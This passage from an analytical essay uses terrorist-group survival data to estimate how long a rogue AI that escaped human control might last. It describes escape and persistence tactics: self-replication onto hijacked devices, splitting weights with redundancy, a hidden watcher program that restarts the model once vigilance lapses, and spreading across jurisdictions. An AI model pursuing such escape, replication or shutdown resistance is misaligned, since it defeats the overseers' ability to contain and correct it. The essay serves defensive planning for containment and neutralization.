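| **Less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple copies on cloud servers and home devices, hard to eradicate |
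| **More capable** | A recent escapee that still depends on a few identifiable computers | A system that has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |

METR's finding applies to the left-hand column and Vermeer's to the right. Like a terrorist group, a rogue AI would be easiest to end when it was new, but that stage could be shorter. Terrorist groups usually need years to grow, while a program can copy itself to a new computer in minutes or hours if it has access.

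### Predictors that carry over poorly

Several other predictors depend on features of human groups that a rogue AI would lack.

| Predictor | Why it matters for terrorist groups | What would happen with a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a leader | A successor may lack the leader's charisma or knowledge | Another copy could take over with the same abilities |
| Violent rival | Members stay to fight a common enemy | Copies have no similar reason to leave, and a rival would compete for the same machines |
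| Large population | The state may be able to tolerate a distant campaign | The number of poorly protected devices would matter more |
| Repression | It can turn people against the police | Seizing or disconnecting people's devices might make them less cooperative |
| Generation | A cause loses its appeal to young recruits | The model becomes outdated as newer ones improve |

The last row may be the most useful. An escaped model's pursuers would have newer models, and it would fall further behind them every few months unless it could improve itself or steal a successor.

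### Reasons to expect a short life

The most capable models run on specialized chips, mostly in large data centers with known owners. An operator can disconnect a customer or turn off the power. No terrorist group has depended so heavily on so few buildings. A rogue AI that had copied itself to one or two rented clusters would be about as vulnerable as a tiny group like the United Freedom Front.

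Smaller models might avoid this dependence. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether AI could spread through cheap internet-connected devices. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic also demonstrated copying across a simplified test network.

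Stored at four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up roughly 15 gigabytes. If each hijacked device has one gigabyte to spare, the model has to be split among 15 devices, and it stops whenever one of them is offline. If each device is online 95 percent of the time, the whole model is available only about 46 percent of the time. Keeping every piece on two devices raises that to about 96 percent. The system would still be slow, because its parts would have to exchange data over home internet connections.

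Anthropic estimated that small models could be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said nobody yet knows how likely an outbreak of such models is. The experiments weaken the argument from data centers only for models well below the most capable ones, and these weaker models would also be worse at avoiding capture.

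The lack of a sympathetic population should also shorten a rogue AI's life. The IRA and ETA relied on people who hid members, gave money or refused to talk to the police. Almost everyone would want a rogue AI gone, and companies that normally compete would have good reasons to share what they knew about it.

But a rogue AI also needs less from the public. It doesn't eat or sleep, it has no disappointed members who might go to the police, and the owner of an infected router can host it without knowing. Terrorist groups depend on communities partly because the groups are made up of people, so a lack of supporters should hurt an AI less than a terrorist group. That lack would matter most if the AI needed humans to pass identity checks or repair machines.

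Defenders would probably have far more computing power than a rogue AI. The AI might have to gather its computing power from scattered devices, while a program built to hunt it could use whole data centers. Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunting program under human control.

More computing power helps defenders only if they know where to use it. They have to search many millions of devices, most of which belong to people who haven't agreed to a search, while the rogue AI needs to keep only a few. A hunting program that could enter all those devices without permission would itself be dangerous. Gruetzemacher expects such programs to be more useful for cleaning up after the authorities have contained an outbreak than for stopping one, because they don't immediately cut off anything the rogue AI needs.

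### Reasons to expect a long life

Exact copying is the clearest advantage a rogue AI would have over a terrorist group. A group that loses its only bomb maker may need years to train another, while a copy of an AI has all the original's skills immediately. Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that copies could also pool what they learn, so that all of them learn from one copy's mistake.

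Exact copies of an AI also share every weakness. If investigators find a phrase that makes one copy reveal itself, or a pattern in its network traffic, the same phrase or pattern should expose the others. Police have to investigate each human cell separately because its members have different habits. A rogue AI could vary its copies to reduce this risk, but small changes might leave the weakness in place, and large ones could damage the copies' abilities or give them different aims.

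AI systems also don't grow old or tired. A militant group has to replace members who marry or lose faith in the cause, but a stored model doesn't change. A model that couldn't learn would still gradually lose its access as passwords expire, manufacturers fix security flaws, and people throw old devices away. Retraining a large model to keep up takes much more computing power than running it.

A rogue AI doesn't age, so it could wait out a defeat. Gruetzemacher describes how one might prepare for this. It could split its weights among many home devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that the authorities were relaxing their emergency measures, the program would reassemble the model and restart it with a record of why it had failed.

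This is why Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a system from acting, from neutralization, which ensures that it can't return. A government that lifts its restrictions after containment alone may face the same threat again. Replacing all the affected hardware would make it nearly certain that the system couldn't return, but few governments would pay for that once the system seemed to have disappeared.

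A hidden copy would still lose pieces as people replace the devices storing it. If they replace a fifth of their devices each year, only about a third of the originals remain after five years. The system could store more pieces or keep moving them, but each extra piece or move gives someone another chance to notice. A long wait also gives defenders time to improve, so the plan works best against a government that becomes less vigilant after a few months.

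A rogue AI's last advantage is that it could run in dozens of countries at once. Police in one country usually can't seize a server in another without permission, so a copy could survive if even one country refuses to cooperate or lacks the staff to help. Terrorist groups with bases in several countries also seem to last somewhat longer, though the evidence is mixed.

Governments that agree on little else might cooperate against a rogue AI, because one that spreads through foreign networks could spread through theirs too. By contrast, few states expect another country's separatists to attack them. Cooperation would still take time to arrange, and Vermeer argues that governments need to plan it before a crisis begins.

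### The chance that one of many attempts endures

A low survival rate for each rogue AI doesn't guarantee that all of them will fail. If each attempt has a chance p of enduring and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts endures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Dugan's list, 6 percent of terrorist groups reach a tenth year. If 6 percent of rogue AIs also lasted that long, 20 attempts would give a 71 percent chance of at least one doing so (1 − 0.94²⁰), and 12 attempts would make it more likely than not. With a survival rate of 1 percent, the chance over 20 attempts would be only 18 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for AI systems, and the 6 percent figure from human groups is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

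Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because many rogue AIs could come from the same few developers and run the same models. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that all 20 systems share a weakness that defenders know how to exploit. If they share it, none endures, and if they don't, each has a 30 percent chance of enduring. The average survival rate is still 6 percent, but the chance that at least one system lasts falls from 71 percent under independence to 20 percent. The outcome is much worse when the shared weakness is missing, however, because about six of the 20 systems then endure.

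Defenders may also learn from each attempt. If every failure reduces the next system's chance of enduring by a tenth, so that it falls from 6 percent to 5.4 percent after the first, the chance that at least one of 20 systems endures is 42 percent. That figure would stay below 46 percent however many attempts followed, because later ones would have almost no chance of success.

But newer rogue AIs may be more capable than earlier ones. If each attempt is instead 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, the twentieth alone has a 37 percent chance.

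| Assumption about 20 attempts, starting from an average or initial rate of 6 percent | Chance that at least one endures |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts with the same chance | 71% |
| A weakness that is either shared by all or absent | 20% |
| Defenders learn, so each chance is a tenth lower than the last | 42% |
| Rogue AIs improve, so each chance is a tenth higher than the last | 98% |

Which of the last two rows is more accurate depends on whether defenders or new models improve faster. Defenders had a mixed record in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI failed to prevent the July attack despite earlier warnings, but that attack led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own.

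Developers can also reduce the number of attempts. Cutting it from 20 to 10 lowers the chance in the first row from 71 to 46 percent, even if no one gets better at hunting down escaped systems.

### Where the analogy fails

Rogue AIs may rise and fall much faster than terrorist groups. Researchers measure a terrorist group's risk of ending by the year because recruitment, arrests and negotiations take months. An AI could spread, lose most of its copies and recover within a week. A ten-year survival rate is therefore an odd standard for a rogue AI, since many generations of newer models would appear in that time. Its failure rate in the first week might be a closer equivalent of a terrorist group's first-year rate.

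Most terrorist groups want people to know they exist, but a rogue AI has little reason to announce itself. If investigators discover only the careless ones, rogue AIs will look short-lived because the list of known cases will leave out the most durable ones.

The biggest problem with applying this data to a rogue AI is that every terrorist group in it was less capable than the states that hunted it. Some groups beat a weak government, and the Taliban outlasted the American army, but they did so by enduring losses until a stronger opponent left. None could plan faster than all its enemies combined or find flaws in their computer systems that no one else could see. The hazard ratios for size, allies and repression come from contests in which the state had more money, more people and better technology.

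Terrorist groups are a reasonable comparison for an AI weaker than its pursuers, since such an AI would also have to hide, find resources and avoid mistakes. The data can't be used to predict how long a stronger AI would last. As an AI's abilities approached those of its pursuers, its chance of being stopped in a given year might fall slowly, or it might drop almost to zero at some point. We don't know which would happen, because no human group has come close enough to matching its pursuers.

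Some researchers think that even a far more capable AI could be stopped. Gruetzemacher builds on earlier RAND work by Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater that relies on physical and mathematical limits no intelligence can get around. For example, no software can override a manual switch at a power station. A superintelligent attacker would then have to use methods that often fail or attract attention, such as persuading people.

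According to the essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, such defenses, if they worked, would also protect against a government or company that used a superintelligent AI to seize power. But they would mainly limit the damage a rogue AI could do, and might not shorten its survival. An AI that can't reach a power station's controls may still be running on thousands of home computers.
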